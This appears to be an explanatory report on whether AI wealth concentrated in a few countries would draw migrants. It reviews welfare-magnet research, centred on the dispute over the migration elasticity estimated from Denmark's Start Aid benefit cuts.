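# Migration pressure and benefit design when AI wealth concentrates in a few countries

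## How income, benefits and borders shape the decision to migrate

AI wealth is the profits, wages and tax revenue from developing, owning and using artificial intelligence. If most of it goes to a few countries that share it with their residents, people elsewhere gain a new reason to move there. Economists have studied a smaller version of this problem for more than forty years. Their welfare magnet hypothesis holds that more generous benefits draw more migrants, or migrants more likely to need benefits. Almost all the evidence comes from economies where most people live on wages, and it mainly concerns payments to people who are poor or out of work.

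The concern about AI wealth and migration is an argument in five steps:

1. AI wealth concentrates in a few countries.
2. Those countries share it with their residents, for example through a basic income, which is a regular cash payment to every eligible person without a means test or work requirement.
3. The gap in living standards draws migrants.
4. Migration, or the fear of it, erodes voters' support for sharing the wealth.
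5. Harmonised income floors (minimum incomes that several countries set by a common rule, at a common level or from common funds) would reduce both the migration and the backlash.

Few countries can build a full AI ecosystem on their own, according to the United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence*. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* adds that AI revenue would expand the American tax base, over which American voters have a say. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises the possibility that some countries will capture most of the profits from AI and share them fairly at home while foreigners lose knowledge jobs to it.

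Most plans for sharing AI wealth are national. Manning's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* describes basic income as the favoured answer to AI job loss and defines it as a payment to every citizen. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed an "American Equity Fund" that would pay every adult in the United States a yearly dividend, funded by an annual 2.5 percent tax on big firms and privately owned land (Addis Fortune, 2025). Whether a plan covers citizens or all adults matters for migration, because a new arrival may count as a US adult years before becoming a citizen, and a payment that newcomers cannot get gives them little reason to come.

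Fewer proposals cross borders. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also calls for international coordination, because owners of capital could otherwise escape tax by moving their capital abroad. The closest precedent for using a common income floor to influence migration comes from De Giorgi and Pellizzari (2006). In *Welfare Migration in Europe and the Cost of a Harmonised Social Assistance*, they suggested a single minimum income for the European Union because differences in benefits were distorting migrants' choice of country.

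### The decision to move

The standard economic account of migration goes back to Larry Sjaastad, who in 1962 treated a move as an investment: a person pays a cost now in return for a higher income later. In the form that Kahanec and Guzi (2022), in *Welfare Migration*, describe, people compare the income they can expect in each possible destination, subtract the cost of getting there and settling in, and pick the best option, which may be to stay. With a single destination and incomes counted by the year, a person gains from moving if

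p·w + (1 − p)·b > y + c

where p is the chance of having work abroad, w the wage there, b the benefit for someone out of work, y the person's income at home, and c the cost of moving, spread over the years of the stay.

Take someone who earns $15,000 a year at home and for whom moving costs the equivalent of $20,000 a year. A job abroad pays $40,000, the chance of having one is 80 percent, and a person without work receives $10,000. Expected income abroad is 0.8 × $40,000 + 0.2 × $10,000, or $34,000. The move would have to bring in more than $35,000 to be worth making, so this person stays, by a margin of $1,000. Suppose the destination now becomes $4,000 a year more generous, in one of three ways:

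| Change abroad | Expected income abroad | Worth moving? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $34,000 | No |
| Out-of-work benefit rises by $4,000 | $34,800 | No |
| Wage rises by $4,000 | $37,200 | Yes |
| New basic income of $4,000 | $38,000 | Yes |

If a migrant's chance of finding work is p, here 80 percent, each extra dollar of wages adds p, or 80 cents, to expected income. An extra dollar of out-of-work benefit adds 1 − p, or 20 cents, because the migrant receives it only when unemployed. An extra dollar of basic income adds the full dollar, because the migrant receives it with or without a job. This holds only if the migrant qualifies on arrival and the government does not recover the money by taxing the migrant's wages. A basic income funded from AI profits would come closer to meeting the tax condition than one funded from payroll taxes.

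Most research on benefits and migration measures how people respond to out-of-work benefits. If a migrant has an 80% chance of finding work, an extra dollar of these benefits adds only 20 cents to their expected income. A weak response to these benefits does not imply a weak response to a basic income, which people receive whether or not they work. If AI displaces work, the chance of finding a job falls and out-of-work benefits count for more.

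Moving is hard for most people, and money is only a small part of the reason. Salmon (2007), in *Calculating the Cost of Emigrating*, quotes a calculation by the economist George Borjas about Puerto Ricans, who may move freely to the US mainland. Between 30 and 40 percent of them did, and the rest gave up the higher income to stay. Borjas inferred that for someone on the verge of leaving, moving carried a cost of $400,000 to $500,000, which at 5 percent interest equals $20,000 to $25,000 a year, indefinitely. He assumed that the income model was right and counted whatever kept people at home as a cost, so the figure is only a rough guide. By that guide, a benefit gap of $2,000 or $3,000 a year would sway only people who were already close to leaving, while a gap of $20,000 a year, which AI wealth might open, would sway many more of those who have so far preferred to stay.

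Other factors also affect the decision, and most fit into the same inequality. Relatives and compatriots abroad lower c by passing on news of jobs and sometimes of benefits. Kahanec and Guzi cite research in which such networks account for more than 70 percent of the variation in migration flows, and suggest that knowing the language or having family in a country may attract people far more strongly than any benefit. Danger at home lowers the value of staying, whatever the income there, so leaving can be the better choice for an asylum seeker (a person who has applied for protection) even if b is zero.

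The formula gives a dollar the same weight in good years and bad, but a cautious person values money more when they have no wage, so the true weight on b is probably somewhat above 1 − p. Oded Stark and David Bloom proposed in 1985 that families use migration to spread their risks. On this view, a safety net abroad makes it less risky to send a family member there, while one at home reduces the need to send anyone.

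All this assumes that people know what they would receive. Interviews with European migrants in the Netherlands, which Kahanec and Guzi summarise, suggest that many do not. The migrants did not mention the welfare system when explaining why they had moved, and most learned how it worked only once they needed it. A simple, widely reported flat payment to everyone might well be better known abroad than the rules of Dutch social assistance.

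A person who would gain from moving adds to migration pressure, the number of people who would move to a country if its rules and their means allowed it. To migrate, that person also needs money for the journey and a way to enter, whether by visa, a successful claim for protection or an illegal crossing. Pressure on a richer destination can therefore rise while the number of arrivals stays flat.

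### What a benefit can change

A benefit in the destination country can attract people who would otherwise have stayed at home, as well as migrants who would otherwise have gone to another country. It can also change who comes, for instance by attracting more people with low expected earnings, even if the total stays the same. And it can discourage return by supporting migrants through hardship that would otherwise have sent them home.

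Studies often measure one of these effects and readers take it for another. Redirection leaves the number of migrants in the world unchanged, because one destination gains what another loses. A benefit that discourages return raises net migration (arrivals minus departures) but not the gross inflow (arrivals alone), so a researcher who counts only arrivals will miss this effect. *The welfare magnet hypothesis and the welfare take-up of migrants*, Corrado Giulietti's review of the field for IZA World of Labor, found virtually no evidence on how benefits and return migration interact. The difference between these effects matters for harmonised income floors. If several rich countries adopted the same floor, migrants would lose one reason to prefer one of them to another, but the gap between these countries and the poorer countries of origin would remain.

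Benefits in the origin country also add to the value of staying. Germany introduced social insurance in the 1880s. *Free vs. Controlled Migration* (Razin and Wahba, 2011) reports an estimate that German emigration between 1886 and 1913 would have been more than twice as high without it.

Economists measure such effects with a migration elasticity, the percentage change in migration that follows a one percent change in something else, such as benefits or income. Kahanec and Guzi used an index of how easily immigrants can get social assistance in 21 rich countries. After allowing for income, unemployment and the existing migrant population, they found that 10 percent easier access went with about 3 percent more immigration, an elasticity of about 0.3. The index covers only four years between 1990 and 2015, and they filled the gaps with the nearest available value, so the estimate is rough.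 Giulietti's review includes an analysis of the 1980 US census that found a similar order of magnitude for benefit levels. A 10 percent rise in benefits went with an increase of less than 3 percent in migration between states by single mothers, a group that responded more than most.

An elasticity describes the response to small changes around existing conditions. The number of people who switch from staying to leaving depends on how many are nearly indifferent between the two, and nobody has measured that for a destination that pays every resident a large sum. Multiplying an elasticity of 0.3 by a tenfold increase in transfers would therefore not give a reliable forecast.

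### Borjas and the American states

Borjas (1999), in *Immigration and Welfare Magnets*, named the welfare magnet hypothesis and gave it its first well-known test. His reasoning starts from the fixed cost of moving. An American on welfare in Texas would have to pay that full cost to move to California, and the difference in benefits is seldom worth it. An immigrant has already decided to pay for a move to the United States, and choosing Los Angeles over Houston adds little to the cost. Immigrants who expect to need benefits should therefore cluster in the more generous states, while American-born recipients should remain spread out.

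There was a good deal of difference to respond to. California's benefits for poor families stood at the median of the states in 1970. By 1990, according to NBER's *Immigrants Tend to Live in High Welfare Benefit States* (1999), a summary of Borjas's work by the National Bureau of Economic Research, they were almost the highest in the country: 20 percent above New York's, 89 percent above those of Illinois and nearly 280 percent above those of Texas. Borjas used the censuses of 1980 and 1990 to see where households with and without cash welfare lived. For 1990 he found these shares in California:

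| Households | Share of those not on welfare | Share of those on welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the United States | 9.6% | 11.5% |
| Immigrant | 27.6% | 37.6% |
| Immigrant, arrived within five years | 28.9% | 45.4% |

The comparison with natives helps separate the effect of migration from that of eligibility. A state with higher benefits will have more recipients even if nobody moves, because more of its residents qualify. That should be true of natives as well, yet the gap between the two columns is less than 2 percentage points for natives, against 16.5 points for recent immigrants. The pattern also held when Borjas left out Mexicans, who might live in California because it borders Mexico, and people from countries that send many refugees.

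The figures support a narrower claim than the name "welfare magnet" suggests. Borjas argued that benefits could also bring people to the United States who would not otherwise have come, and keep people who would have left, but his data concern redirection among people already in the country. Even the evidence for redirection is weaker than the table suggests. Much of the clustering arose because immigrants with little education were especially likely to live in California, and Borjas acknowledged that the results were statistically rather weak, as Giulietti and Wahba (2012) point out in *Welfare Migration*. *Welfare magnet hypothesis*, a page on Open Borders, a site that favours freer migration, also questions the theory, arguing that natives know the benefit system better than newcomers do and might therefore respond to it more.

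The economist Madeline Zavodny raised the most damaging objection, which was that new immigrants go where earlier immigrants live. If those earlier immigrants happened to settle in states that later paid high benefits, newcomers will appear to be drawn by the benefits when they are following their relatives. Borjas had checked for ethnic enclaves and did not think they explained his result, so the disagreement was about how well anyone could separate the effect of benefits from the effect of existing immigrant communities.

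In 1996, Congress barred most newly arrived legal immigrants from means-tested federal benefits for five years, and some states replaced part of the lost support with their own funds. In *New Immigrants' Location Choices* (2005), Neeraj Kaushal examined whether newcomers shifted towards those states. Low-skilled unmarried immigrant women, who had the most to gain, hardly did. This is better evidence than a snapshot of where immigrants live, because family networks also influence where people settle, and they change more slowly than benefit rules.

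Two further sources deal with immigrants without legal status, whom the census does not identify. *Immigration, Legal Status, and Public Aid Magnets* found no support for welfare migration in a national survey of farmworkers that recorded legal status. Bet On It's *Griswold on Immigration and the Welfare State* reproduces figures showing that, between 2000 and 2009, the unauthorised population grew by 35 percent in states with low social spending and by 11 percent in states with high spending. Since these immigrants could not claim the standard benefits, the growth figures are a poor test of how benefits affect people who can. They do show that the correlation between spending and settlement can change sign from one group to another.

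### Early evidence from Europe

De Giorgi and Pellizzari made the first estimates for Europe. They took 3,038 people who had moved from outside the 15 countries then in the European Union, had arrived in 1970 or later and had settled in one of 14 of them, and matched each person with wages, unemployment and benefits in all 14 countries in the year of arrival. In their model each country d has a score V, a weighted sum of those conditions, and the probability that a migrant chooses it is

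P(d) = exp(V_d) / [exp(V_1) + … + exp(V_14)]

The data determine the weights. The model covers only people who have already decided to leave, so the denominator does not include the option of staying home. Like Borjas's table, the model measures how benefits redirect migrants among destinations and cannot show whether benefits led anyone to leave their country.

De Giorgi and Pellizzari found that migrants tended to choose countries with higher benefits, but that wages mattered far more. The weight on wages was over ten times the weight on benefits. A rise of one standard deviation in benefits had, on average, 27 percent of the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in wages. The two ratios differ because benefits varied proportionally much more across Europe than wages did, and reviewers sometimes quote one and sometimes the other. The expected-income formula also gives wages more weight.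 In the example above, a 1 percent rise in the wage is worth $320 to the migrant and a 1 percent rise in the out-of-work benefit is worth $20, a ratio of 16 to 1. The low weight on benefits may reflect that most migrants expected to work, and it would not carry over to a country where many residents lived on transfers.

In *Welfare migration in Europe* (2009), the journal version, De Giorgi and Pellizzari called the effect of benefits on migration "significant but small", but thought it could still do harm. They imagined two identical countries, each with 6 percent unemployment and benefits of €5,000 a year, that split arriving migrants evenly. If unemployment rises to 7 percent in one and falls to 5 percent in the other, about 4.5 percent of the flow shifts to the country with lower unemployment, as economists would want. If the country with higher unemployment also raises its benefits by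 20 percent and the other cuts its benefits by 20 percent, nearly all of that shift disappears.

### Free entry and restricted entry

Benefits may also affect which people migrate, and entry rules can reverse the effect. In Razin and Wahba's account, a generous welfare state redistributes income from high earners to low earners. Where people can move freely, this gives low-skilled migrants a reason to choose generous countries and high-skilled migrants a reason to avoid them. Where a government controls entry, voters have a fiscal reason to prefer high-skilled migrants. Native workers may disagree about immigration over its effect on wages, since low-skilled arrivals compete with some of them and complement others. But every taxpayer gains from a newcomer who pays more in taxes than he or she receives in benefits, and more generous benefits strengthen the reason to select such migrants.

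To test this, Razin and Wahba studied migrants living in 16 western European countries in 2000. Some came from another of the 16 and were free to live and work in any of them. Others came from ten other rich economies, such as the United States and Japan, or from 23 developing countries, and needed permission to do so. For each pair of countries, they divided the number of high-skilled migrants by the origin country's high-skilled workforce, then subtracted the same ratio for the low-skilled. They related this difference to the destination's social spending per head in earlier decades.

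Higher benefit spending went with a less skilled mix of migrants among people who could move freely, and a more skilled mix among those who needed permission. A 1 percent rise in spending improved the mix by about 3.5 percent for migrants from rich economies and about 2 percent for those from developing countries, or 2.5 percent after adjusting for the quality of schooling. In the simplest estimates, the result for developing countries was not always statistically significant. It became clearer when Razin and Wahba predicted each country's spending from its legal tradition (English, Scandinavian or French-German), which long predates the migration. This method assumes that legal tradition affects the skill mix only through benefits. That is a strong assumption, because legal traditions also differ in how they regulate work.

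So where governments restrict entry, the skills of the people who arrive reflect whom governments admit more than whom benefits attract. The finding on free movement comes from 16 fairly prosperous countries, and it doesn't show what would happen if a country with a large basic income opened its borders to much poorer ones. The argument for welcoming skilled migrants depends on wages being a large part of the tax base, so it would be weaker in an economy that ran on AI wealth. If most public revenue came from AI profits, even a well-paid newcomer might receive more in basic income than they paid in tax.

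### Why correlation cannot settle the matter

Giulietti and Wahba plotted social spending against the schooling of immigrants in 21 rich countries and found that countries that spent more had a larger share of immigrants with only primary education. Generous benefits may have attracted these immigrants, but the same pattern could also arise if migrants were drawn by prosperity, stability and good government, and the countries offering these happened to pay good benefits as well.

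Immigration may also affect benefits. Governments change benefits in response to immigration, and spending per head changes even without a policy change if migrants claim more or less than natives do. Some researchers have found that immigration modestly raised welfare spending, while others have found that low-skilled immigration reduced it. A simple correlation between benefits and immigration therefore overstates how strongly benefits attract migrants if immigration raises spending, and can hide that attraction if voters respond to immigrants by cutting benefits.

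Total social spending is a poor guide to what a newcomer can claim. Nearly 60 percent of Italy's social spending goes on pensions, which are of little use to a 28-year-old who has just arrived. Higher benefit use among immigrants than natives is even weaker evidence that benefits attract migrants, as Giulietti and Wahba stress, because discrimination in hiring would produce the same pattern. Allen, Fernández-Reino and Ruiz (2025), in *Immigration and the welfare state*, add that migrants may differ from people who stay in ways that no survey records, such as their attitude to risk, and that these differences can affect both the decision to move and later benefit claims.

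Comparing each country with itself over time removes the influence of permanent features such as language and location, but it does not rule out reverse causation, in which immigration changes benefit spending. Giulietti and colleagues tried to address this with data on 19 European countries. They used the number of parties in the governing coalition to predict unemployment-benefit spending, reasoning that larger coalitions spend more for reasons unconnected with immigration. Higher spending was associated with slightly more immigration from outside the EU before this correction, but the estimated effect was essentially zero after it. Giulietti's review concludes from this and similar work that there is no strong support for the hypothesis that generous benefits attract migrants, and that unemployment, wages, networks and distance explain most migration.

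Allen and colleagues, with another decade of research to draw on, are less dismissive. They conclude that the most robust studies generally find that generous benefits can influence where people go, chiefly among those most likely to depend on them, such as refugees and people joining their families. Those studies mostly use official records to follow individuals before and after a government changes what newcomers receive. Researchers have argued most about the case of Denmark.

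## Denmark's benefit cuts and the dispute over what they show

Denmark cut benefits for one group of immigrants in 2002, restored them in 2012 and cut them again in 2015, without changing anyone else's. This is closer to an experiment than a comparison between countries or American states is. Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven (2020), in *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis*, estimated that the lower benefits reduced net immigration by about 5,000 people a year, an elasticity of 1.3. Adema (2026), in a comment with the same title, reanalyzed the case and estimated the elasticity of arrivals at 0.28. A 10 percent cut in benefits would lower net migration by 13 percent on the first estimate, and arrivals by less than 3 percent on the second.

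The comment circulated as a draft in 2025, and the Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published studies, issued it in July 2026. The original authors do not appear to have published a reply, but they anticipated several of the objections in their paper.

### Start Aid

In January 2002, a new government that relied on the votes of the anti-immigration Danish People's Party announced Start Aid (*Starthjælp*), which took effect that July. Immigrants from outside the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland received a lower rate of cash assistance until they had lived in Denmark for seven years. A centre-left government repealed the scheme in January 2012, and a centre-right one brought it back in September 2015. That month the government bought advertisements in Lebanese newspapers to tell refugees about the cut, since many of those heading for Europe passed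 through Lebanon.

Married couples with children faced the largest cut, 50 percent, and the average was about 40 percent. The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *Welfare Migration; Yes It Exists* puts the monthly payment for a childless couple at nearly $2,500 before the cut and just under $1,300 after it. The payment for a single parent with one child fell from $1,500 to $900.

Refugees had little to live on besides benefits. About 10 percent had a job after a year in Denmark, 19 percent after two years and 32 percent after three to five. For someone with a 10 percent chance of work, an extra dollar of out-of-work benefit adds 90 cents to expected income. If benefits influence anyone's choice of country, they should influence refugees' choices. Immigrants who came on work or study permits could not claim the benefits, so the cut did not affect them.

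Even under Start Aid, Danish benefits roughly matched those of the other Nordic countries with housing support included, and they exceeded those in the rest of Europe. The scheme could therefore only change the plans of people who saw Denmark and another country as close alternatives.

### The comparison with EU immigrants

Agersnap and colleagues used registers covering the whole population of Denmark from 1980 to 2017. They measured net migration as the yearly change in the number of foreign-born residents. They then used a difference-in-differences design to compare people from outside the EU, whose benefits changed, with people from countries that belonged to the EU in 2001, whose benefits did not. If net migration fell by 6,000 in the affected group and by 1,000 in the other, they would attribute 5,000 of the fall to the policy and the remaining 1,000 to something that affected both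 groups.

The two groups had been growing at different rates for two decades, so a direct comparison would have been misleading. Agersnap and colleagues fitted a straight line to each group's net migration between 1980 and 2001, extended it to 2017 and measured how far the actual figures departed from it. This detrending assumes that, without Start Aid, each group would have stayed on its line for another sixteen years.

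They also left out everyone under 30. In 2002 Denmark had introduced a "24-year rule", which let people join a spouse there only if both were at least 24, and this would have reduced immigration whatever happened to benefits. They set the limit at 30 rather than 24 because some couples would wait until they were old enough. They also excluded Bosnians, because the war of 1992–95 and a special Danish law had caused a large spike in arrivals that would have distorted the trend.

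With these adjustments, migration in the two groups followed similar trends for twenty years, then diverged after July 2002. Non-EU migration fell for four years and settled about 5,000 people a year below its expected level, a shortfall equal to 4.2 percent of the non-EU immigrants living in Denmark in 2001. It returned to trend four years after the cuts were repealed and fell again after they were reintroduced.

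To estimate an elasticity, they sorted immigrants into 12 groups by origin, marital status and number of children, since the cut was deeper for some families than for others. An extra $100 a month in benefits went with extra net migration equal to 0.44 percent of the 2001 immigrant population. They converted this into an elasticity as follows:

elasticity = 0.0044 × (average monthly benefit in 2001, in hundreds of dollars) ÷ (net migration in 2001 as a share of the immigrant population)

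The estimated elasticity was 1.29, with a standard error of 0.23 and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. Estimates that used other age limits or excluded Syrians ranged from 1.35 to 1.53.

The registers also recorded why each person had permission to stay. Almost all of the response came from people with asylum or family permits, who could claim the benefits, and the estimate for work and study permits was close to zero. This makes it unlikely that Denmark had simply become less attractive to everyone from outside the EU. But comparing permit types cannot separate the effect of the benefit cut from that of any new rule aimed at refugees and families.

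### Synthetic Denmark

A war in a country of origin raises asylum migration from outside the EU but not migration from inside it, so EU immigrants are a poor guide to what refugees would have done without the benefit cuts. The Syrian civil war was the event most obviously likely to distort the comparison, because refugee numbers peaked around the time that Start Aid returned. Agersnap and colleagues therefore also compared Denmark with Nordic countries that received refugees from the same wars but had not changed their benefits.

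They used the synthetic control method, which Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller had applied to California's tobacco policy in 2010. A researcher compares the country of interest with a weighted average of several others, choosing the weights so that the average tracks that country as closely as possible before the policy. The gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. For Denmark between 1991 and 2001, the best match was 47 percent Finland, 36 percent Norway and 17 percent Sweden.

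Migration to Denmark fell below that of its synthetic control after 2002, caught up after 2012 and fell below it again after 2015. Syrian migration to Denmark peaked in 2014 and 2015, when Danish benefits were high. In the other three countries it peaked in 2016, after Denmark had cut benefits again.

The gap was much larger than in the comparison with EU immigrants, but Agersnap and colleagues advised against relying on its size. They could not remove people under 30 from the other countries' data, so the 24-year rule affects the result. The gap may also count some refugees twice. A refugee who chooses Sweden over Denmark because of the cut lowers the Danish figure and raises the Swedish one. If everyone Start Aid deterred had gone to another Nordic country, the estimate would be about double the true effect.

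### The trouble with a net elasticity

Adema, an economist at the University of Innsbruck, starts with the figure of 1.3. Net migration can come out small, zero or negative, so a percentage change in it can be huge, undefined or of the wrong sign. Suppose a country receives 20,000 immigrants a year, cuts benefits by 40 percent and then receives 16,000. The elasticity of arrivals is 0.5, because arrivals fell by 20 percent. The elasticity of net migration depends on how many people happen to be leaving:

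| Departures a year | Net migration before | Net migration after | Change | Elasticity of net migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | −50% | 1.25 |
| 16,000 | 4,000 | 0 | −100% | 2.5 |
| 22,000 | −2,000 | −6,000 | +200% | −5 |

In every row, the cut deters 4,000 people. In the last row, net migration goes from a negative number to a more negative one, which works out as a percentage increase, so the elasticity changes sign. Adema calculates that lowering net migration in the Danish data by just 3,700 people a year throughout the period would have doubled the elasticity without changing the number of people the cut deterred.

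The choice of base year also raises the figure. The formula divides by net migration in 2001, although the trend was rising and implied higher numbers for later years. Adema's figures imply a base of about 7,400 people. A fall of 5,000 is 68 percent of that base, but if migration would otherwise have grown to 10,000, the same fall is only 50 percent.

None of this affects the estimate of 5,000 people a year, which is a count. Net migration to Denmark was also positive throughout the period, so the figure of 1.3 validly describes what happened there. It would be a mistake to apply it to a country with a different balance of arrivals and departures, or to compare it with elasticities of arrivals from other research.

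### Residents who turned 30

The count has a problem of its own. Agersnap and colleagues measured net migration as the yearly change in the number of immigrants aged 30 and over, but that number changes for four reasons:

change in residents aged 30+ = arrivals − departures + residents turning 30 − deaths

An Iraqi who came to Denmark in 1993 at the age of 22 and never left would enter the figures as a new immigrant in 2001, on turning 30. Denmark had taken in many young people in the 1990s, so far more immigrants turned 30 than died. These birthdays raised the apparent level of net migration and, because their number was growing, made the trend before 2002 look steeper than it was. In 2001, the number of immigrants at each age dropped sharply below 30, so fewer were about to reach that age, and measured net migration would have fallen short of the trend whatever the government did about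 benefits.

When Adema subtracted recorded departures from recorded arrivals instead, net migration of people aged 30 and over averaged 1,900 a year below its earlier trend between 2002 and 2011, compared with 3,900 under the original measure. (The 5,000 figure is higher because it refers to the years when the effect was largest.) About half of the apparent fall therefore came from changes in the number of residents turning 30, not from migration. The stability of the original results under age limits of 24 and 18 offers little reassurance, because residents reaching those ages affect the measure in the same way.

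One result in the original paper is harder to explain this way. Agersnap and colleagues also used residence permits to estimate the effect on inflows alone, and found it 91 percent as large as the effect on net migration. A count of newcomers with permits should exclude people who already lived in Denmark and only got a year older. But the permit data begin in 1997, so the trend behind that estimate is based on five years of data.

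### Iraqis, Afghans and Syrians

Synthetic Denmark matched the real one in total migration but not in migrants' countries of origin. In 2001 the real Denmark received many more Iraqis and Afghans than the synthetic one, and fewer Russians. Migration from Iraq and Afghanistan then fell steeply across the Nordic countries, which would have reduced Denmark's total more than its neighbours' even with benefits unchanged. In 2011, just before the repeal, Denmark was receiving an unusually large share of Syrians, who soon began to flee their country in huge numbers. Together, these coincidences produce a fall after 2002 and a rise after 2012, as one would expect if benefits attracted migrants.

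Adema points out that Denmark's share of Syrians fell while the number coming to Denmark rose. Among 12 European countries, it took 6.6 percent of Syrian arrivals in 2011 and 2.9 percent in 2015. Its share of Syrian asylum applications fell from 9.5 percent to 3 percent. Denmark was paying full benefits for nearly all of that time, so the increase was not due to Denmark becoming more popular with Syrians relative to other countries.

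The point about Syrians applies mainly to the Nordic comparison. In the comparison with EU immigrants, leaving Syrians out raised the elasticity slightly, to 1.41. Adema also accepts that the overall direction of the distortion depends on events in every country of origin, not only these three.

### Other restrictions

Each change in benefits came with other changes in policy, both in Denmark and in countries that refugees might have chosen instead:

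| Benefits | Other changes in Denmark | Changes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cut, July 2002 | The 24-year rule and stricter conditions for sponsors of a spouse; narrower grounds for asylum; an end to applications from abroad; a seven-year wait for permanent residence instead of three | Sweden and Finland relaxed their rules over the following years |
| Restored, January 2012 | Removal in May 2012 of limits on marriage migration that had begun in 2011 | Sweden offered Syrians permanent residence from September 2013 |
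| Cut again, September 2015 | Temporary status for many war refugees; a three-year wait before they could bring family; confiscation of assets above about €1,300; withdrawal from the UN resettlement programme | Germany signalled a welcome to refugees in August 2015 |

The 2002 change that could have reduced immigration the most was to asylum law. Denmark had been granting "de facto" status to people who fell outside the international refugee convention but feared, for example, being called up to fight. That status accounted for 3,116 permits in 2001, more than half of those granted to refugees. Its stricter replacement admitted 132 people in 2004. Refugees in 2001 also sponsored nearly one family member each, so the loss of about 3,000 permits could mean more than 5,000 fewer immigrants a year. This figure covers all ages and is a rough upper limit, since some of these people would have qualified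 for another status and the benefit cut may have deterred others from applying. Even so, the change in asylum law could have produced an effect as large as the one Agersnap and colleagues attributed to benefits.

They listed most of these reforms themselves and thought that those of 2002, apart from the 24-year rule, probably had a limited impact. Their main defence was that after the 2012 repeal, when hardly any other rules changed, migration recovered by as much as it had fallen. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the recovery after 2012 came from higher benefits or from the wars that were driving people to Europe.

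### Adema's estimates

To separate the two, Adema looked at each country of origin in turn. He took the share of its emigrants who chose Denmark in the last year before a reform, out of all those who went to any of 12 European countries, and applied that share to later years:

expected arrivals in Denmark = share choosing Denmark before the reform × total arrivals in the 12 countries

If 100,000 Syrians came to the 12 countries in some later year, the 2011 share of 6.6 percent would imply 6,600 for Denmark. An actual figure of 2,900 would then count as a shortfall of 56 percent, however many Syrians Denmark had received before. He predicted departures in a similar way, from the rate at which people from the same origin left the other countries. He then divided the percentage gaps by the average benefit change of 40 percent and gave the three periods equal weight. Standard errors are in brackets:

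| Period | Arrivals | Immigrant population at the end | Asylum applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low benefits, 2002–2011 | −34% (11) | −16% (7) | −62% (9) |
| High benefits, 2012–2015 | +6% (24) | −1% (6) | −23% (18) |
| Low benefits, 2016–2017 | −3% (4) | −2% (1) | −51% (13) |
| Elasticity | 0.28 (0.23) | 0.14 (0.08) | 0.77 (0.21) |

The plausible range for the elasticity is −0.2 to 0.7 for arrivals, zero to 0.3 for the immigrant population, and 0.4 to 1.2 for asylum applications. Adema calls the asylum estimate only marginally significant, but it is well above zero relative to his own standard error.

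The average for arrivals combines periods with very different results. The fall of 34 percent after 2002 implies an elasticity of about 0.85 for that decade, while the later periods imply almost none. The first decade, by far the longest period, supports the view that benefits matter, but it also had the most other restrictions. The 24-year rule contributes to the fall because the data include people under 30.

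Asylum applications to Denmark fell below expected levels after both benefit cuts, but they did not rise above those levels in the years when Denmark had restored full benefits. In those years they were also lower than expected, though not significantly.

### How well the assumptions hold

The method requires four assumptions. The first two are that Start Aid did not change how many people left each country of origin for Europe or how often migrants left other European countries. Both are reasonable because Denmark is small. The other two are that, without Start Aid, Denmark's share of migrants from each country of origin would have stayed constant, and so would the rate at which migrants left Denmark relative to the rate elsewhere.

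Adema concedes that other Danish restrictions probably violated these last two assumptions. Since those restrictions also deterred migrants, he regards his estimates as upper bounds, and the abstract gives the elasticity of arrivals as "at most 0.28". This reasoning is sound for the cuts of 2002 and 2015, at least as far as Danish policy goes, but weaker for the years after 2012. Denmark's share in 2011, before most Syrians had left, may poorly predict its share of a much larger group once Sweden and then Germany had become more welcoming. If Denmark's share would have fallen anyway, higher benefits could have attracted some people without the method detecting it, and the true response would be larger than the estimate.

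Adema's own checks also produce higher numbers. When he compared Denmark only with its Nordic neighbours, the elasticity of arrivals rose to 0.70, with a standard error of 0.11. Arrivals were 41 percent below the expected level after the first cut, 23 percent above it after the repeal and 24 percent below it after the second cut. The 23 percent figure is not statistically significant, but Agersnap and colleagues reported the same sequence. Adema warns that a comparison with close neighbours may exaggerate the response, because people who avoid Denmark are likely to go to those countries instead. A calculation based on the median country of origin gave an elasticity of 0.41.

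Another check used immigrants from the EU, whose benefits never changed and whose elasticity should therefore be zero. The estimate was 0.24, almost as high as the main one. Adema infers that part of the response among non-EU immigrants reflects changes in Denmark's general appeal. Adjusting for that appeal would have different effects in different periods. Between 2002 and 2011, arrivals from the EU were 21 percent above expectations while arrivals from elsewhere were 34 percent below, so the adjustment would make the effect of the first cut larger. After the repeal, EU arrivals rose much more than others did, so it would make the effect of the repeal smaller.

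The original standard errors may also be too small. Benefits changed only three times in 37 years, and each change affected all the non-EU family types at once, so the 12 groups provide much less independent evidence than 12 unrelated groups would. Adema could not determine how much larger the standard errors should be because he did not have the individual records.

### Skills

Borjas's theory predicts that lower benefits deter people with poor job prospects more than others, so the average education of new arrivals should rise. Adema tested this with the EU's labour force survey, comparing the share of graduates among non-EU immigrants in Denmark with the share among people from the same region who arrived in other western European countries in the same year.

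Compared with 1999–2001, the graduate share in Denmark was 0.7 percentage points higher under the first cut, 6.4 points higher after the repeal and 2.6 points higher after the second cut. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the largest came when benefits were high. One possible explanation is that Denmark's hostile politics put off educated migrants, who seem especially sensitive to right-wing populism.

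The null result is also somewhat at odds with the original finding that the cut reduced only asylum and family migration. If that finding is right, people with work and study permits should have made up a larger share of arrivals, which would be expected to raise the share of graduates. But the standard errors for the later periods are 5.6 and 7.3 points, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate change.

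### The size of the effect and the decision behind it

An elasticity of 0.28 is a better starting point for arrivals than 1.3, because it accounts for where people came from and does not depend on the number of departures. Its uncertainty range includes both zero and the 0.7 from the Nordic comparison. It happens to be close to Kahanec and Guzi's equally rough estimate of 0.3 for access to social assistance. Asylum seekers appear to have responded more strongly to the cuts, as one would expect of people unlikely to find work soon. Even for them, a future benefit is worth less than its face value, because Denmark pays it only after approving the claim. If half the applicants from a country succeed, a promised dollar is worth at most 50 cents to someone from that country choosing where to apply.

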